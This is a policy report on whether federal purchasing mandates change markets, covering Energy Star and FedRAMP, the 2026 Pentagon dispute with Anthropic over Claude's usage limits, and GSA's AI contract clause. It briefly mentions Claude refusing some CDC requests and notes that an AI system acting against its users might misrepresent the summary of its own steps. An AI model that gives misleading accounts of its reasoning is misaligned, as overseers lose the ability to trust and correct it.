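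| Orange Book | Too small to support the higher grades | Government evaluators | Lost federal sales | Modest at C2, high at B2 and above | Not at C2; yes at the higher grades | C2 features became ordinary; the higher grades died out |
| Clipper chip | About 9,000 devices | The government designed the chip | None | Over $1,000 per device for the buyer | Yes, other devices could omit the chip | Private buyers refused it |

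### Three meanings of "it worked"

People who say a mandate worked may mean that vendors signed the form, that the government got a better product, or that the whole market changed. None of these guarantees the others.

Signed assurances are the easiest form of compliance to get. Defense contractors vouched for their own security for years while most fell short. Agencies can also comply only on paper. They bought OSI software that they reportedly never installed. By 2013 they had to get 7.5 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, and ITIF reports that civilian agencies met the target largely by buying certificates, which let the holder claim renewable power that someone else generated.

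FedRAMP gave the government a more closely examined product without changing what private customers bought. Energy Star had nearly the opposite result. The market changed, but most computer owners, including agencies, weren't getting the energy savings. *2004 Status Report Savings Estimates for the ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Program* (Webber, Brown and McWhinney, 2004) estimated that 98 percent of computers sold met the label's requirements, yet fewer than 10 percent had the power-saving features switched on.

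Few studies check whether a mandate changed the government's own purchases before measuring its effect on the private market. Simcoe and Toffel did so for green buildings in California. They first confirmed that cities with a policy registered 0.56 more green government buildings a year than matched cities without one, then looked at private developers.

The next table ranks the seven candidate conditions by how much they matter for the second and third outcomes. "Necessary" means only that no case succeeded without the condition.

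| Condition | For changing the whole market | For getting the government a better product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working products exist by the deadline | Necessary | Necessary |
| Changing every product costs less than splitting the line | Necessary where the vendor's own product has to change | Not needed |
| Someone checks, and failure costs money | Not needed if complying is cheap | Necessary if complying is costly and hard to see |
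| Government is a large buyer | Helps | Helps |
| Other large buyers ask for the same thing | Helps | Helps a little |
| The requirement is cheap to check | Can't be separated from cheap compliance | Helps |
| The rule outlasts the product cycle | Can't tell | Can't tell |

### One version for everyone

The strongest pattern is that vendors changed everything they sold when this cost less than keeping a second version. Energy Star computers, C2 operating systems and George W. Bush's 2001 order on standby power, the electricity a device draws while switched off, all fit this pattern. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, put the cost of the change at up to about $1 per device, against about $10 of electricity saved over six years. Dell's head of government relations promised that the company would bring its mainstream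 desktops below one watt for all customers, but that statement doesn't show whether Dell did so.

FedRAMP vendors built separate government clouds, and defense suppliers isolated the part of their network that held protected files. Products with the higher Orange Book grades also ended up serving mainly government buyers. In 2014, Lipner found only one surviving product from that group, a descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP system sold by the defense company BAE Systems.

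Vendors under FedRAMP preferred separate versions of their products, even though copying software costs almost nothing. This was largely because they needed the government's permission for significant changes. So the cost of offering a single version depends partly on how the government writes the rule. A rule that described the result and left vendors free to update their products might have had a different effect, and FedRAMP's new route may eventually show whether it does.

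Customers' objections can also make a single version more expensive, as they did with Clipper.

The condition doesn't apply when a mandate spreads through something other than the vendor's product. California developers put up green buildings because nearby architects had trained for public work. Simcoe and Toffel also cite Corts (2010), who found that government purchases of cars able to run on either gasoline or ethanol led local filling stations to supply more ethanol. BIM probably spread partly this way, through shared standards and trained staff.

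### Products that already worked

One condition was that the required technology already existed in products. Energy Star used a feature found in laptops, and C2 described controls that commercial operating systems largely had. OSI was the clearest failure on this condition because it had few finished products and a working rival.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is one of the few works that compare several federal technology standards. Its main example of success is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in the 1970s and companies then used around the world. It counts OSI as largely a failure. It also reports that Clipper and a federal standard for digital signatures were poorly received, and that neither matched industry practice. Companies had already settled on RSA for digital signatures, but the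 government rejected RSA partly because it could also keep messages secret.

The signature standard was only a couple of years old when the Council wrote, so the Council judged it early. The comparison is also flawed because, if a standard succeeds by matching existing practice, the government may have contributed little to its spread.

Compliance across the industry seems to depend on whether vendors have a working product by the time buyers must ask for it. Britain's building information modelling (BIM) mandate fits this pattern, because the modelling software existed from the start and the standards arrived before the deadline.

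Government agencies have sometimes helped create new products that they badly wanted and were willing to pay for. ITIF credits the Defense Department and NASA with helping to commercialize integrated circuits and jet engines, and in 2020 the health department committed to buying hundreds of millions of doses of a COVID-19 vaccine before anyone had one. But a typical purchasing mandate tells an agency to buy something it didn't ask for and gives it no extra money. After decades of directives on cleaner vehicles, alternative fuels made up 1.1 percent of the federal fleet's fuel use in 2021.

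Having a working product isn't enough, however. IBM had a working B2 operating system and gave it away for lack of buyers.

### Checks and penalties

Energy Star suggests that a purchasing mandate can work without enforcement. For 18 years manufacturers tested their own products and agencies faced no penalty for ignoring the purchasing rule, yet the label came to dominate the computer market. Manufacturers had little reason to cheat because the power-saving feature cost almost nothing, and anyone could see whether a monitor went dark.

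Self-certification worked much worse when complying was expensive and the buyer couldn't see the result. Far more defense suppliers claimed to meet the security rules than met them, and DeLancey found inaccurate accessibility claims from nearly every library database vendor. In such cases the government needs someone to check vendors' claims and a penalty for vendors that fail.

Nearly every provider answered FedRAMP's July 2026 test message, which carried a threat of removal. But the threat applied only to vendors, and many agencies kept using services that FedRAMP had never approved. A mandate can therefore need enforcement against agencies that buy noncompliant products as well as against vendors that sell them.

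A requirement that's easy to check is easier to comply with and to enforce. For the order requiring federal agencies to buy products with low standby power, the Department of Energy first proposed a definition of standby that depended on each product's "primary purpose." After talking to manufacturers, it switched to the lowest power a device draws while plugged in, so that one test would work for every product. It then published manufacturers' figures online, partly so that competitors could catch false ones. Harris and colleagues report that the list grew from 80 products to nearly 1,500 in a year, although many of the new entries may have been existing models that hadn't been listed before.

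The simpler test also had a gap, because a device with a switch that cut the power completely scored zero even if its owner never used the switch. Automated accessibility scans have the same problem.

Market-wide change doesn't require cheap checking, because vendors put their standard products through C2 evaluations even though these were slow and costly. The cases provide little other evidence about whether cheap checking helps, because the requirements that were easiest to check, such as a limit on watts, were also among the cheapest to meet. Either the easy checking or the low cost of meeting them could explain why vendors complied.

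### The size of the government's orders

The government bought at most a tenth of US computers, so the size of the federal market can't fully explain why computer makers joined Energy Star, though Webber and colleagues wrote that its "sheer size" pushed them to. The Pentagon dominates the market for missiles, yet there's no sign that its security rules changed what ordinary commercial customers get.

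The cost of the change seems to have mattered more than the government's share of the market. Vendors still need enough government sales to make complying worthwhile, and Clipper had too few.

Harris and colleagues better explain why a modest buyer had such influence. They recall that manufacturers paid little attention to Energy Star until Clinton's order, then joined "almost overnight," partly because they expected other buyers to follow the government. Several of these researchers worked for the Department of Energy or its Berkeley laboratory, which promoted such programs, and the first labelled products were probably already in development when Clinton issued the order. Even so, an order can matter more for how it changes vendors' expectations of other buyers than for the purchases it covers.

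### Other buyers with the same demand

Section 508's reporting form spread because universities began to ask for it, and European public buyers adopted a similar standard. Large private clients helped spread BIM in Britain. The National Research Council noted that, outside government, the American National Standards Institute and the bankers' association had also adopted DES, and thought the standard could survive even if the government stopped endorsing it.

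Energy Star didn't need other buyers to get started, though, and other buyers don't always help change the whole market. When state governments demand FedRAMP-style security, vendors gain customers for their separate government version and have less reason to merge it with the commercial one. Extra demand spreads a standard to the wider market only if it comes from customers who buy the ordinary product.

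Government buyers also have to make the same demand. ProMarket's *Green Public Procurement Was Supposed to Reduce Emissions. It's Also Reducing Competition* (2026) argues that when US states set different rules for low-carbon construction materials, a national producer can spread its compliance costs across all of them, while a regional one must repeat the work for each state or withdraw. Before the Common Criteria, operating system makers faced a similar burden from separate American and European security evaluations.

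### Rules that last

A vendor shouldn't redesign a product for a rule that will be gone before the product ships. CMMC and the software attestation form seem to support this, since vendors that waited to comply saved money.

Keeping a mandate in force for a long time clearly isn't enough to secure compliance. Section 508 has been enforceable for 25 years and agencies still break it, and products rated at the Orange Book's higher grades found few buyers in about 15 years. It's harder to say whether a long life is necessary, because the rules that ended early were also expensive and unpopular, and their cost may explain both the weak compliance and the early end. OSI was required for nearly five years, but its products weren't ready, so keeping the requirement longer might only have prolonged the waste.

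Vendors act on how long they expect a rule to last. Nobody recorded those expectations in these cases, so the evidence here is two reasonable judgments rather than measurements. The National Research Council reported that doubts over whether the government would renew DES had troubled the market, even though the government renewed the standard every time. Harris and colleagues thought federal buying could support a new product only if vendors saw the commitment as "firm, credible, and sustained."

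One advantage of lasting rules is that the government can tighten them. According to Energy Star, the power limit for a sleeping computer or monitor fell from 30 watts to 2 watts or less over the years. The first limit was easy to meet, and the program might have achieved little if it had stopped there.

### How much the cases can prove

With seven mandates, many different rankings of the seven conditions would fit the evidence. The cases also aren't a random sample. They leave out DES, and a set with more early successes might make mandates look better.

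The main weakness of this evidence is that hardly any of the cases have a comparison group. The best study of spillover covers green buildings in California, not software or any of the seven mandates, and its before-and-after results were unclear.

Several standards were already spreading when the mandates arrived. Laptops had sleep features before Clinton's order, and BIM use in Canada, which had no national mandate, was at least as high as in Britain. Webber and colleagues tried to account for this by counting only the labelled products that people wouldn't have bought without the program. But that count depends on a forecast of sales without the program, so it can't prove the program's effect.

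The published estimates for standby power are weaker still. Harris and colleagues projected that after five years federal agencies would save about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and the whole country nearly 4,000. For the national figure, they assumed that half of the wider market would follow the federal standard by then, so about 94 percent of the projected savings depend on the spillover that the mandate was supposed to produce.

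Vendors also faced pressure from other laws and policies. Universities had their own legal reasons to demand accessible software. When Bush signed the standby order, Japan's government and manufacturers were working toward a one-watt target for many products, the European Commission had a voluntary code with industry, and members of Congress had proposed mandatory limits. A company like Dell, which sold in all these markets, might have redesigned its computers even without the order.

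Comparisons within a single mandate are more convincing because the period and the buyer stay the same. Under Section 508, vendors added cheap features such as screen readers more readily than costly captions. C2 spread while B2 didn't, but that comparison is less clean because the 1987 policy required only C2. These comparisons are the main reason to rank the cost of a single version above the government's market share.

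The standby program could have provided a better test. The Department of Energy narrowed a list of 52 product types to 20, leaving out cordless phones, answering machines and others because it thought agencies bought few of them. If standby power had fallen faster in the listed products than in similar unlisted ones, that would have been decent evidence that the order caused the change. Harris and colleagues wrote only 18 months into the program, too early to compare the two groups, and no later study seems to have done so.

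## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

The seven mandates all required vendors to add something, such as a sleep feature or a security audit. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead pressed Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. The dispute is the most direct test so far of federal buying power over a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

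### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

The best account of the early events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies this as a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules, so the two sides negotiate their own dispute procedure.

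Anthropic already had a separate version of Claude for government, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial product. The military could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The contract terms prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

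In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

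On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to every vendor. In a memo, he gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. Tillipman points out that Hegseth also told the department in the memo to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That instruction could cover safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

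Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep untrustworthy suppliers out of its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

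The government responded in three steps:

- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

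Agencies including the General Services Administration, the Treasury and the State Department began cutting Anthropic off within days, but the contract talks continued. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here," but the two sides didn't reach a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed the deal, which took only a few days to negotiate. According to Tillipman, the published excerpts permit "any lawful use" and refer to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

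On March 2, Altman announced amendments that prohibited the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Defense intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Tillipman credits public backlash for the change. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store.

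Tillipman doubts that the amendments are worth much. The surveillance ban applies "consistent with applicable laws," and the government decides what those laws allow. The word "intentionally" could also let the military collect information about Americans as a by-product of other work.

OpenAI says its main protection is technical, because it runs its models only in the cloud, controls the safeguards and can check whether the Pentagon respects its limits. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted the deal partly because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a system during an operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, since a company that controls the safeguards can presumably block a request. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Tillipman notes that it's unclear which term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful use.

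### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

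| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a 2010 defense purchasing law | The 2018 supply chain act |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Measures at issue | The designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings | The designation only |
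| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable because of the need to move quickly |
| Outcome | Anthropic won, August 27, 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts, such as a foreign spy hiding malicious code, and not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It hadn't told Congress what milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected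 Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) deals only with the decision to exclude Claude under the 2018 act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority held that the government didn't need to show a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version's behavior through training, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

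The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted, and each could find support in Michael's memo. He argued that Anthropic's risk rose when it insisted on terms stricter than the law, and further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The majority emphasized the refusal, and Lin emphasized the press. Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years without losing government work, which supports the Pentagon's account. But the usage limits had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

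### Appeals and current use

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling.

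For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, so civilian agencies may buy Claude.

Several agencies cut off Claude soon after Trump's order, but the government as a whole didn't stop using Anthropic's products. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude in April. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. There seems to be no public list of the agencies that have used Claude since the September ruling.

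### Refusing a supplier and punishing one

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a buyer can choose its suppliers, and the Pentagon's case starts there. A commander who relies on an AI model needs to know it will work during an operation. The Pentagon can't fully inspect a model's reasoning, the vendor trains every new version, and Anthropic had named two lawful uses it wouldn't support. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon phone them for permission when it needed an exception.

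The government cited two incidents as evidence of the risk. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to control lawful military uses of a critical product.

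The incidents are weak evidence of sabotage. The disease agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The executive took no action to stop the military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to it.

Anthropic's side accepts that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude but objects to the additional measures. It argues that a military buyer's concern about battlefield reliability can't explain why the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, should block Claude, or why a company that makes uniforms shouldn't use it for accounting.

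Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act further weakens the security argument, because in making it he treated Claude as essential to national security. The government can reply that a product may be both essential and unreliable, and that a buyer would want to force a change in exactly that case. But its lawyers didn't explain why the government would seek to work on Mythos with a suspected saboteur.

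The designation under the 2018 act falls between choosing a supplier and punishing one. It covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, but that includes Anthropic's work for other contractors, which the Pentagon couldn't stop only by ending its own agreement. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading of the wording is plausible, but it would let the Pentagon apply a security label to a company over an ordinary disagreement about contract terms.

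### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman argues that both companies were wrong to try to settle public questions through contracts. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and the public often can't read them. OpenAI published parts of its agreement but didn't say what kind of contract it was, so outsiders can't tell which rules apply when the two sides disagree.

Suppose the military used an AI model for surveillance that the vendor thought the contract prohibited. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor would generally have to keep working and seek money later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it would have only the remedies it had negotiated. If the model reached the military through another company's software, that company's contract might matter more than the vendor's own. The vendor might be able to end the agreement, but by then the surveillance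 would already have happened.

Tillipman therefore wants Congress and the courts to decide questions about domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. This is consistent with Tillipman's support for purchasing rules that require AI testing, because a published testing standard would apply equally to every vendor, while the Pentagon's AI terms depended on private negotiations with each company.

The criticism of contracts is convincing, but it leaves open what a vendor should do before Congress acts. Anthropic's restrictions were hard to enforce and applied to only one company's model, but they covered uses that Anthropic believed existing law didn't address.

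### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was mostly Anthropic's forecast that the full measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions." One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

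Government lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because the court had blocked the measures by then. The reports do show that the early scare didn't do lasting damage to Anthropic's wider business, but not how much faster the business might have grown otherwise.

Defense contractors are the customers most likely to leave now. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor could legally keep Claude for work unrelated to its defense contracts, but some may find it simpler to use one AI model for everything.

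### Which threats changed a vendor's terms

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions while negotiating over GenAI.mil, before the government had punished it. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" after a few days of talks and made its agreement public hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Fear of similar treatment may have influenced OpenAI, but the company had a commercial reason to agree regardless. Altman also expected a competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

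Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons despite the threats to end its $200 million agreement and to designate the company, and despite the possible use of the Defense Production Act. It said that giving up those limits would undermine the reason for its founding. The Pentagon's threat to stop buying was less credible than it looked, because the military had come to depend on Claude. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used government powers to keep the technology if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

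Most of the government's leverage over Anthropic came from threatening to make its private-sector customers choose between Anthropic and the military, which the government conceded in court it had no authority to do. The loss Anthropic forecast from the full measures was at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

OpenAI changed its terms after its users, its employees and some Google employees objected. Computer companies had similarly resisted the Clipper chip because they feared losing private customers. A frontier AI company also has to keep researchers who could easily work elsewhere, so accepting a government demand that they oppose can hurt the company more than losing the contract would.

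Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have given in if the full measures had lasted, because Lin blocked them after 27 days. The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force, and Anthropic responded by asking for a rehearing.

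## What US agencies now require of AI vendors

On March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed extending the Pentagon's main demand to civilian contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, would have let the government use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's policies.

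GSA dropped both terms from the next draft. It rewrote the clause, 552.239-7001, in June and again in the fall, and the final version took effect on October 19. The clause applies well beyond GSA's own purchases because many agencies buy through contracts GSA has negotiated. Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists the Federal Supply Schedule (a catalogue of approved vendors) among the contracts GSA meant the clause to cover. The March draft counted anyone entitled to buy through GSA as "the Government," which for information technology includes state and local governments.

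### The orders and memos behind the clause

Trump's Executive Order 14179, on American leadership in AI, led the White House budget office to issue two memos, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. BuildSmart (2026), a blog from the law firm Bradley, points out that M-25-22 directs all agencies to adopt requirements like GSA's.

A second order shaped the clause more directly. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," issued in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and political neutrality. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance that required transparency and documentation from AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

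The July 2025 order took about 15 months to become a GSA contract term, and by then GSA had dropped most of the wording about the principles.

### The ban on refusals

The March draft said an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on its vendor's "discretionary policies." It added that this rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

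A model can refuse a request because it was trained to, or because the vendor runs a separate filter that blocks certain topics. The draft seems to have banned only the filters. It made no exception for dangerous requests. No federal law required vendors to filter out requests for help with biological weapons, so such a filter is arguably a discretionary policy, and a vendor could have breached its contract by leaving it on.

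The draft's one exception was that an agency and a vendor could agree to change these terms for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have kept its limits.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft dropped both the ban and the any-lawful-purpose license. Crowell & Moring add that the new license covered only the purposes set out in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the October text in detail and doesn't mention the ban returning. The final clause does override a vendor's terms of service where they conflict, so a vendor can keep a usage policy but can't use it to avoid a duty in the clause.

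Civilian agencies and the Pentagon now differ in what they require of AI vendors. In a January memo, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. GSA proposed a similar requirement but dropped it after one round of comments.

### Three texts in seven months

| Term | March | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, unless built into common commercial products | Language models the government buys and gives its data to, including document and productivity tools |
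| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must "maximize" use of US-run models | Vendors needn't pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Political neutrality | Full list of principles, naming diversity programs as a "dogma" | Same list without the mention of diversity | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | The vendor answers for every "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own clause | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
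| Shutdown costs if the government ends the contract over a breach | No limit | Only after written notice and a chance to fix the fault, with a cap | Capped at 25 percent of the order |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

Most of the changes favored vendors. Crowell & Moring considers the June draft's protections on shutdown costs a real improvement, and that draft also exempted vendors from handing over source code, model weights or trade secrets. The right to suspend a system at any time worked against them.

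The supplier rules caused the most trouble in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the rules would bind developers and operators with no government contract. The main contractor had to identify which of four roles each supplier played (building the model, hosting it, adapting it or delivering the finished product) and attach the matching clause. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but called the duties unworkable for companies that publish a model's weights for anyone to download (PSC, 2026). Such companies may not know who their users are.

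Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected, citing the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles." Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the October text largely takes this approach.

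### What the final clause demands

Suppose an agency buys a tool that searches its case files and drafts summaries. The main contractor built the tool, a cloud company runs the model, and a third company trained the model and published its weights. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarizes the final text and sets out who has to do what.

The clause covers this purchase because the language model is a material feature of the product and the government's data goes into it. It wouldn't apply if the contractor had only used a chatbot in its own office. The cloud company handles the agency's files, so the contractor has to pass the clause on to it. The company that trained the model never sees the files and falls outside the definition of a subcontractor.

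The contractor then has four duties:

- It must make its best efforts to check subcontractors when choosing and overseeing them.
- It must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.
- It must be able to show that it complies, through the terms it passed down, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks.
- It must give the agency guidance, documents and technical means wherever compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.

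The 72 hours would start if the contractor learned that the cloud company had kept the agency's prompts to train a product for other customers. The March draft had set the same deadline for security breaches and also required the vendor to send daily updates until it had dealt with the breach.

The March and June drafts gave the government ownership of its inputs and the AI's outputs, and barred vendors from training models on either. The October text adds a definition of "government usage context," which protects records that reveal how the government works even if no single record does. For example, a thousand routine questions about one company could show that an agency is about to investigate it. Jessica Tillipman, whose criticism of the Pentagon's AI contracts is in the previous section, had proposed a similar test at GSA's listening session in July.

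### What survived of the "unbiased AI principles"

GSA cut the list of principles and the ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. The contractor must now make reasonable efforts to train and configure the model to favor accuracy and objectivity and to indicate uncertainty.

Tillipman, quoted in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), thinks the changes show that the requirement was unworkable both technically and contractually, though GSA couldn't abandon it while the executive order stands. The contractor must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks, even though the clause no longer lists them all.

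The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and fears officials could use it to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor, but expects the shorter version to do significantly less harm. The Alliance for Digital Innovation sees many improvements but says several terms could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

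Both worries are reasonable, because the wording is loose enough for an official to read it either way. GSA could resolve much of this by publishing the tests it uses, but the March draft said it had no obligation to disclose them.

### What the clause asks about dangerous models

Neither the March draft nor the October provisions that Wiley and Will describe mention dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Three terms come close to addressing these risks.

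The closest of these to an AI safety requirement is a duty to report weaker safeguards. The contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints," increases bias or makes the model's answers less accurate. This could matter a good deal if a vendor would otherwise loosen its filters without telling anyone. But the notice can come after the change, the vendor decides what counts as material, and the clause sets no minimum for guardrails, so a model launched with none would not violate it.

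The government may also run automated tests of the model for "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government," which is broad enough to include a test for dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't have to run any tests, and they would apply to a model that an agency is already buying. There is no passing score. An agency that disliked the results could suspend the model, but the vendor could keep selling it to everyone else.

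The March draft also required a means of human oversight, including a readable summary of the steps an AI system took to reach an answer. The summary would help an official trace a mistake. It would be little help in judging whether the system might act against its users' wishes, since such a system's summary might misrepresent its steps.

The GSA clause is a data protection rule, which is a sensible thing for a central purchasing agency to write. GSA didn't design it as an AI safety requirement, so it would be unfair to judge it as one.

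### How firmly the clause is in place

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its standing purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the June notice that asked for comments, had mentioned this option. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the agency's memo on deviations, let contracting officers use the new wording at once and required them to use it from the effective date. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but hasn't given a date.

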